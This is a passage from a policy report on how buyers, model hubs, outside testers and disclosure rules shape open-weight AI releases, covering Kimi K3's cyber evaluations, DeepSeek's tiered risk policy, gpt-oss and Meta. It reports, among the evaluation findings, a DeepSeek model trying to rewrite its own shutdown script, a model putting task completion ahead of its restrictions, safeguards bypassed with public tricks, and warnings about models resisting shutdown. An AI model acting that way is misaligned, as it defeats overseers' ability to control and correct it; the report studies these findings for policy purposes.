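The effect of such a rule would depend on what it required. Requiring a model card would change almost nothing, because nearly all popular models already have one. A buyer that insisted on all four of RAND's criteria for testing open weights would have had only one family of models to choose from. Buyers have the most influence when they ask for something that some good models already have and other developers could add fairly quickly. The EU's training-content summary is a reasonable candidate, since dozens of developers have published one and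 others that could afford to publish one have not.

Demands from buyers matter more for open models than for closed ones, because under the AI Act's open-source exemption, developers only have to publish basic information. A business that wants more has to ask for it, and if the developer refuses, the business can only choose a different model.

Public bodies could also use scores such as those in *MÖVE*, the benchmark for the German public sector, to compare documentation before they choose a model. But a low score would do a developer little harm unless public bodies had agreed on a minimum score in advance.

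### How a hub shapes what developers write

A hub can influence far more developers than any one buyer, because it controls the pages where their models appear. Hugging Face has used this power mostly to make suggestions. It offers a template for model cards, with guidance on each section, and its society and ethics team built a tool that checks whether certain sections are filled in. But a developer can leave the card out, and according to Chakraborti and colleagues, a repository without a README file has a blank page.

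What the hub displays may matter more than its advice. Wu and colleagues note that users can sort search results by downloads or likes, and that models near the top are easier to find. A popular model can therefore become more popular, whatever its card discloses. Hubs could instead make models more prominent if their developers report safety tests. Wu and colleagues make the more modest proposal that platforms automatically check for missing sections, including those on limitations and intended use.

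Some evidence suggests that a hub's software can change documentation. In the 2022 sample, only 639 cards had a section on environmental impact, and training tools had automatically generated roughly 85% of these. Liang and colleagues also found that the share of cards with such a section was rising, while the share with a limitations section was falling.

Automation worked for carbon emissions because a program can estimate them while training runs. A program can't calculate whom a model might harm, so the tools produced only headings with placeholder text for risks. A hub could make these gaps obvious by replacing the placeholder with a notice that the developer has disclosed nothing about risks. It could also refuse to list a model until its developer had either filled in the section or chosen that notice. This requirement would annoy people who upload small experiments, so a hub might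 apply it only above a certain number of downloads.

Hugging Face could also write some of the missing documentation itself. At 40 minutes a card, the rate in the experiment, one employee could write cards for 500 models in a little over eight working weeks. That would be a small expense for a company that hosts millions of models. But its staff could describe only what they could find publicly or test themselves, and the information most often missing is what the developer did before release.

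Gated access, which LAION used for its cleaned dataset, gives a publisher more control over who gets the files. Its main advantage for disclosure is that users must meet the publisher's conditions before downloading. This is as close as a hub comes to a restaurant grade in the window, and a publisher could put its most serious warning in those conditions.

An access gate does little to contain a model once someone has downloaded it, as the leak of Meta's first Llama model showed. It also discourages some of the scrutiny that open weights are supposed to allow. Chakraborti and colleagues, for instance, excluded gated repositories from their study because they could not see the contents. Publishers normally decide whether to gate their own models, so the careless developers who most need a gate are the least likely to use one.

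### Testing without the developer's consent

Outside testers can supply information that a developer would prefer not to publish. They can test an open model without the developer's permission or knowledge. They can also keep the same version indefinitely, whereas the provider of a closed model may change it during a study.

Kadasi and colleagues ran all 500 sentiment models and compared the results with their model cards. They concluded that about 88% of model authors had overstated performance. Some of the difference may be innocent, because models often do worse on text unlike the text their developers tested them on. But these were the most downloaded models of their kind, so exaggeration evidently hadn't put many people off.

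Testing the largest models costs far more. The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights alone would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, many times what a home computer has. Anyone is allowed to test such a model, but only companies, governments and well-funded laboratories can do so on their own hardware.

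Irregular's report, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, describes strong results for Kimi K3 on separate hacking tasks. The model was especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. It adapted publicly known techniques, built its own tools and checked each stage before starting the next.

### The government tests of Kimi K3

Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already examined Kimi K3. CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

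The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test of how well a model can develop exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks as of June 2026. The leading American models were well ahead of both.

The two agencies also had models attack a simulated company network in a series of steps ending in data theft. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports how far the models got on average.

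| Model | Average step reached |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

The later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models is wider than it looks from the numbers. Even so, the agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

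They also tested whether the model would refuse to help with exploit development and offensive operations. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it helped with both, and its safeguards did not stop it. GLM-5.2 likewise refused none of the offensive-cyber tasks in the earlier outside test.

The timing made this a good test of whether outside criticism can influence a release. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real*, reports that the joint assessment came four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights on 27 July. Four days was too short to retrain a model of that size, but Moonshot could have postponed the release and trained the model to refuse such requests. It could also have offered the model only through its own service. Instead, Moonshot released the weights with the agencies' findings already public.

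The findings may even have made Moonshot's model more attractive to some users. A regulator would read "the most capable open model for cyberattacks" as a warning, but a security professional who wants to test a client's defences might take it as a recommendation, and a criminal certainly would. Outside evaluations of capability are therefore an unreliable way to punish a developer, though they are useful to people who have to prepare for attacks.

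These evaluations also give developers little reason to disclose more. The agencies choose models largely for how powerful they are, so a developer that publishes a thorough risk report can expect the same scrutiny as one that publishes nothing. Disclosing more also exposes a developer to the risk that outsiders will contradict what it publishes, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 score.

Testers could correct this by evaluating the documentation along with the model. For each release, they could repeat the developer's main safety tests and publish whether they got the same results. If the developer reported no safety tests, testers could say so at the top of their findings, next to the widely read capability scores.

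## Have these mechanisms changed what developers release, and when?

Moonshot published Kimi K3 even though two governments had just reported that its safeguards did not work. Other developers have postponed open models, tested them more rigorously or withheld the weights, but outside pressure may not be the reason.

A change in a release counts as evidence that these mechanisms work only if it came after the pressure and affected the release's timing, its licence, the tests before it or what the model can do. There should also be no better explanation, such as a company withholding weights because it wants to sell access, its government told it to, or its lawyers fear a suit. An order to withhold a model is not one of the mechanisms judged here, though a legal duty to publish information is.

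### How disclosure rules have worked in other fields

Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades show how easy it is to mistake a coincidence for an effect. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California and estimated that grading had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there would have fallen anyway. Applying the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading produced the same apparent effect.

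The health benefit that made the grades famous is therefore doubtful. Researchers who study open models face the same problem with far fewer cases, because they have only a dozen or so large developers to compare.

Disclosure about drinking water is a more convincing success. A 1996 US law required water suppliers to issue yearly reports on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead, in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), followed 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to their customers, reduced their violations by 30% to 44% as a result.

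Households can hardly switch water companies, so the suppliers must have been responding to something other than lost customers, perhaps complaints or embarrassment. This is encouraging for open models, whose users mostly pay nothing. But the water rule had advantages that model cards lack. The government set fixed limits for contaminants, suppliers delivered the report to people's homes, and a supplier could provide cleaner water to the same people the following year. A model developer writes its own tests, chooses its own limits and can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

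### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek has made the clearest change of policy. In *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, an earlier account of its models, DeepSeek said it published all its weights under the permissive MIT licence. On 3 December 2026, it released a 12-page summary of a new risk policy that allows it to withhold some weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the policy in detail.

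DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now decide separately whether to offer a model through its own service and whether to let people download it. It looks at four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
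|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | An analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | The committee's approval, and an internally documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

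A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. If a model comes too close to one, the company can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to a Chinese news report, *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网, 2026).

Suppose the best open model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L2. One that scores 82 is in L3, even if it is mediocre at everything else. Judging each area separately is a strength of the policy, because an average across many benchmarks could hide one dangerous ability.

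The policy's weakness is that both reference points move. If a rival publishes an open model that scores 70, a DeepSeek model that scores 55 drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. The same upward drift affects comparisons of marginal risk. The red lines could stop this drift, but the policy requires a red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy requires the company to turn off its service-layer safeguards and test every model it plans to open, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026). These safeguards are filters that run on DeepSeek's own servers and don't come with the downloaded files. They can make a large difference. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and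 12% with them.

Testing the model without its filters is better than testing only the chatbot on DeepSeek's website. But such a test is easier to pass than the worst-case test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, because the model's trained refusals remain in place. A downloader can remove those refusals too, and the policy, as Liu and ChinaTechNews describe it, does not require DeepSeek to test the model without them.

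### Who can check the safety margin?

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The company may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. It also requires the teams that evaluate a model's safety to be independent of those that manage its release. That should help, but the committee members and evaluators still work for the company that wants to publish the model.

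DeepSeek promises that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model, but it does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. Anyone with enough computing power can test a released model against its rivals and work out roughly which tier it belonged in. Outsiders can't check the safety margin in the same way, because the policy's red lines are not numerical and rest mainly on expert judgement.

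The EU's AI Office could ask for the analysis if the model had systemic risk, because the open-source exemption would not apply. Otherwise, DeepSeek is accountable mostly to itself. Liu doubts that companies will strictly follow safety rules they wrote themselves when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

The policy also conflicts with what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in July 2026. According to *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, an article in the Russian weekly АиФ, he called open source an unshakeable principle, even for the most powerful models, and said he saw no advantage in closed ones. АиФ took the remarks from Russian retellings, so the exact wording is uncertain. If the report is broadly right, DeepSeek went from an unconditional promise to a conditional one in five months.

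But DeepSeek has not yet withheld anything under the policy, and Exame points out that it named no model it would keep closed. The first real evidence would be if DeepSeek offered a strong model on its service but released the weights months later or not at all. Even then, the company might have held back the weights to earn more from the service.

### Why did DeepSeek change its policy?

Critics had been complaining about DeepSeek for more than a year. In 2025 the American agency CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines and found that, with publicly known tricks, the models complied with harmful requests in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* also reports that downloads had risen by more than 1,000% since January, so users were plainly not punishing the company. The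 complaint about missing safety tests for V3.2 followed that December, and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades.

DeepSeek may already have been testing more than its critics knew. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the company had run frontier-risk evaluations internally. DeepSeek had not announced the results. The policy may therefore have changed DeepSeek's documentation and promises more than its testing.

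In September 2025 DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 and V3 models in *Nature*, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). *Nature*'s news service said at the time that the researchers had added details on safety in response to peer reviewers. A journal can refuse to print a paper, so researchers have some reason to answer its reviewers. But the weights had been public for at least eight months by then, so the reviewers changed the documentation and had no effect on the release.

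The new policy shows signs of European influence. "Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term, and DeepSeek's four areas nearly match the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess, though the Code adds radiological and nuclear dangers to the chemical and biological ones. Liu also reports that DeepSeek considers a model's behavioural tendencies and the resources it can use as well as its capabilities, which closely follows the Code. Several Chinese companies had received requests for information from the AI Office, but outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek was among them.

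The policy also has Chinese influences. It refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the 2025 edition of the government's AI Safety Governance Framework showed growing concern about the misuse of open models and loss of control. They thought this voluntary framework might preview standards and possibly regulations. According to Actualno, the September 2026 edition warned that the most powerful models could get round their safeguards and resist being shut down. Actualno considers DeepSeek's policy a direct result of this change in attitude.

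Chinese officials may not need to issue an order to influence what developers release. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) conclude in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has played a substantial part in developing Chinese open models and is not guaranteed to continue. A company that relies on this support has good reason to take notice when official documents start to describe open models as a danger. Chow noted in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that an earlier DeepSeek document on training data and the risk of hallucination appeared while Beijing was increasing its oversight.

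Money is another possible motive. The Russian business magazine Inc. Russia points out that companies may become more dependent on DeepSeek's cloud service if they can't run its best models on their own machines. Liang's reported remarks in July count against this motive, although companies sometimes change their minds about what is profitable.

The policy's similarities to the Code suggest that disclosure law influenced its wording, and its references to Concordia's work suggest that outside experts did too. Neither establishes why DeepSeek decided to have a policy at all. DeepSeek faced so many pressures to adopt one within a few months that the timing doesn't show which of them led to the decision.

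### The two delays of gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed its open model twice in 2025 and gave a different reason each time. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in March that the company would publish an open-weight language model, and promised extra work before release because people would modify it. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, saying that the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that was worth the wait. On 11 July, about a week before the new release date, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He explained that no one could take the weights back after release. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

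Nothing in the first explanation suggests outside pressure. The second describes the kind of caution that disclosure and criticism are supposed to encourage, and OpenAI's worst-case study and METR's review of it are evidence that OpenAI did the work.

METR's review is among the best evidence that outside scrutiny can affect a release, because OpenAI adopted some of METR's recommendations before publishing the weights. But the adopted recommendations affected the tests and documentation, and nothing suggests that anyone outside the company caused the delay.

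Competition could explain some of the delay. Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open model, on the same day Altman announced the second postponement, and OpenAI may have wanted time to improve its own model. The published study compares gpt-oss with Kimi K2, which would fit either explanation. Competition also helps to explain why OpenAI returned to open weights. After DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source.

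### Meta's turn to closed models

Meta has changed which models it releases openly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of open models, explaining that selling access to AI was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 the company followed its open Llama models with a closed one, Muse Spark. It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer.

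Zuckerberg's statement about safety came first, which is consistent with Meta having become more cautious. But Meta also had less reason to give its best model to competitors, because Llama 4 had flopped and the company had begun spending enormous sums on researchers and data centres. Open weights had also recently helped to expose the problem with Llama 4's leaderboard score, which embarrassed Meta.

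Opening Muse Glimmer is some evidence against a simple fear of criticism or lawsuits, since an open model attracts both. A company might also open it to keep developers interested in its technology while earning money from its best model. On the public evidence, this commercial explanation is at least as good as the safety explanation.

Meta's reputation for safety improved over the same period. The company rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index between the previous edition and July 2026. We cannot tell from the overall ranking how much of that rise, if any, came from keeping its flagship model's weights private. If keeping weights private does help a company's grade, such rankings could encourage developers to close models that were safe enough to open.

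### Safer weights from Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber capabilities, according to Actualno. This would be more useful than a filter on a website because it would come with the downloaded files. The reduction might not last, because someone with the right data can teach a model what its developer left out. OpenAI's attempt to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology seems to have achieved little.

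Outsiders would need scores for the models before and after the reduction, and again after hostile fine-tuning, to know whether the change matters. The cause is also unclear, since both companies operate large cloud businesses and have to consider the Chinese authorities, foreign customers and the same safety concerns as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's models seem to have become safer before its new policy. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the Chinese company Fangcun AI found that version 4.1 was substantially safer than earlier versions and approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun also found cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following its restrictions. Global Times is a state newspaper and Fangcun works in AI safety, so neither is a neutral source, but anyone can repeat such tests on the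 weights.

Thinking Machines Lab tested Inkling less than a year after OpenAI had done similar work on gpt-oss, and may have been following the example of OpenAI's published study. If so, disclosure worked by showing a willing competitor what to do, with no need for punishment. But a new American company with wealthy backers might have run these tests anyway.

Among the Chinese developers, Moonshot remains the clearest case of no visible effect, because it released Kimi K3 on schedule.

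### How few releases come with safety results

SemiAnalysis reportedly found that only 3.6% of 857 Chinese open models had published safety results. Actualno dates the analysis to October 2026 but does not explain what counted as a safety result or which models were included.

The proportion of flagship models with safety results could be much higher than 3.6%. The nine companies have 857 models, or about 95 each, so the count must include many variants as well as flagships. A developer might test one large model and publish several smaller versions without separate results.

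Because the count combines several years, it also can't show whether developers are improving. If they had published results for none of the first 800 models and then for 31 of the last 57, the total would still be 3.6%, even though more than half of the recent releases had results. A useful count would list each year's main releases separately.

The figure also measures publication rather than testing, and DeepSeek reportedly tested its models without publishing the results. Still, unpublished tests are of little use to a reader who wants to hold a company to account.

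RAND's review of how developers test open models and the low scores for risk in the Foundation Model Transparency Index support the same conclusion independently of the SemiAnalysis count. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones in capability but far behind in safety.

Company policies have spread more widely than test results. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including Meta and Nvidia. None of the twelve was Chinese, so DeepSeek's policy is a real addition. But writing such a policy takes much less work than running the tests it promises, and RAND completed its discouraging review after most of these policies had appeared.

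### Can pressure make releases worse?

A developer can avoid some criticism by writing vaguer documents, and California's SB 53 also gives large developers a legal reason to do so. It would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had crossed its red lines, because they rest on expert judgement. A numerical limit would be more useful to outsiders, but it would expose the company to more risk.

Developers that must report every test they run, but can choose which tests to run, may also avoid those they expect to fail. David Dranove and colleagues found a similar response in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). After New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, doctors and hospitals responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, and health outcomes became worse overall. The remedy is for a regulator, hub or outside laboratory to choose at least some of a developer's tests.

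Some developers' licences exclude whole markets. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 denied rights to people and companies based in the European Union, as did its Llama 4 licence. Licences for several of Tencent's Hunyuan models exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. The AI Act's disclosure duties do not explain all of these exclusions. Meta complained about unpredictable European regulation in 2024, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was over privacy and the use of Europeans' posts for training.

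These exclusions mostly affect people who obey them. A hospital in Lyon won't use a model that its lawyers say it has no right to run, but a criminal there can still download a copy from someone else. The exclusions therefore deprive the public of some of the benefits of openness while leaving most of the risk in place.

Withholding weights avoids that problem, and is right if a model is too dangerous to release. But it also ends the independent testing that open weights allow. If a developer withholds a model's weights mainly to escape embarrassing tests, pressure for accountability has made the developer less accountable. DeepSeek's policy could have this effect for its most capable models, because outsiders would have to trust DeepSeek's account of a model they could not download.

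When one developer withholds a model out of caution, users can also move to another developer's models. Inc. Russia expects that if DeepSeek closes its best models, companies that need to keep confidential data on their own machines will turn to open models from Alibaba, Moonshot and others. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published its policy, alongside news that Alibaba had opened another Qwen model. If a less careful rival published a stronger model than one DeepSeek was withholding, DeepSeek's rules could move the withheld model down to L1, where it would no longer need the ethics committee's approval.
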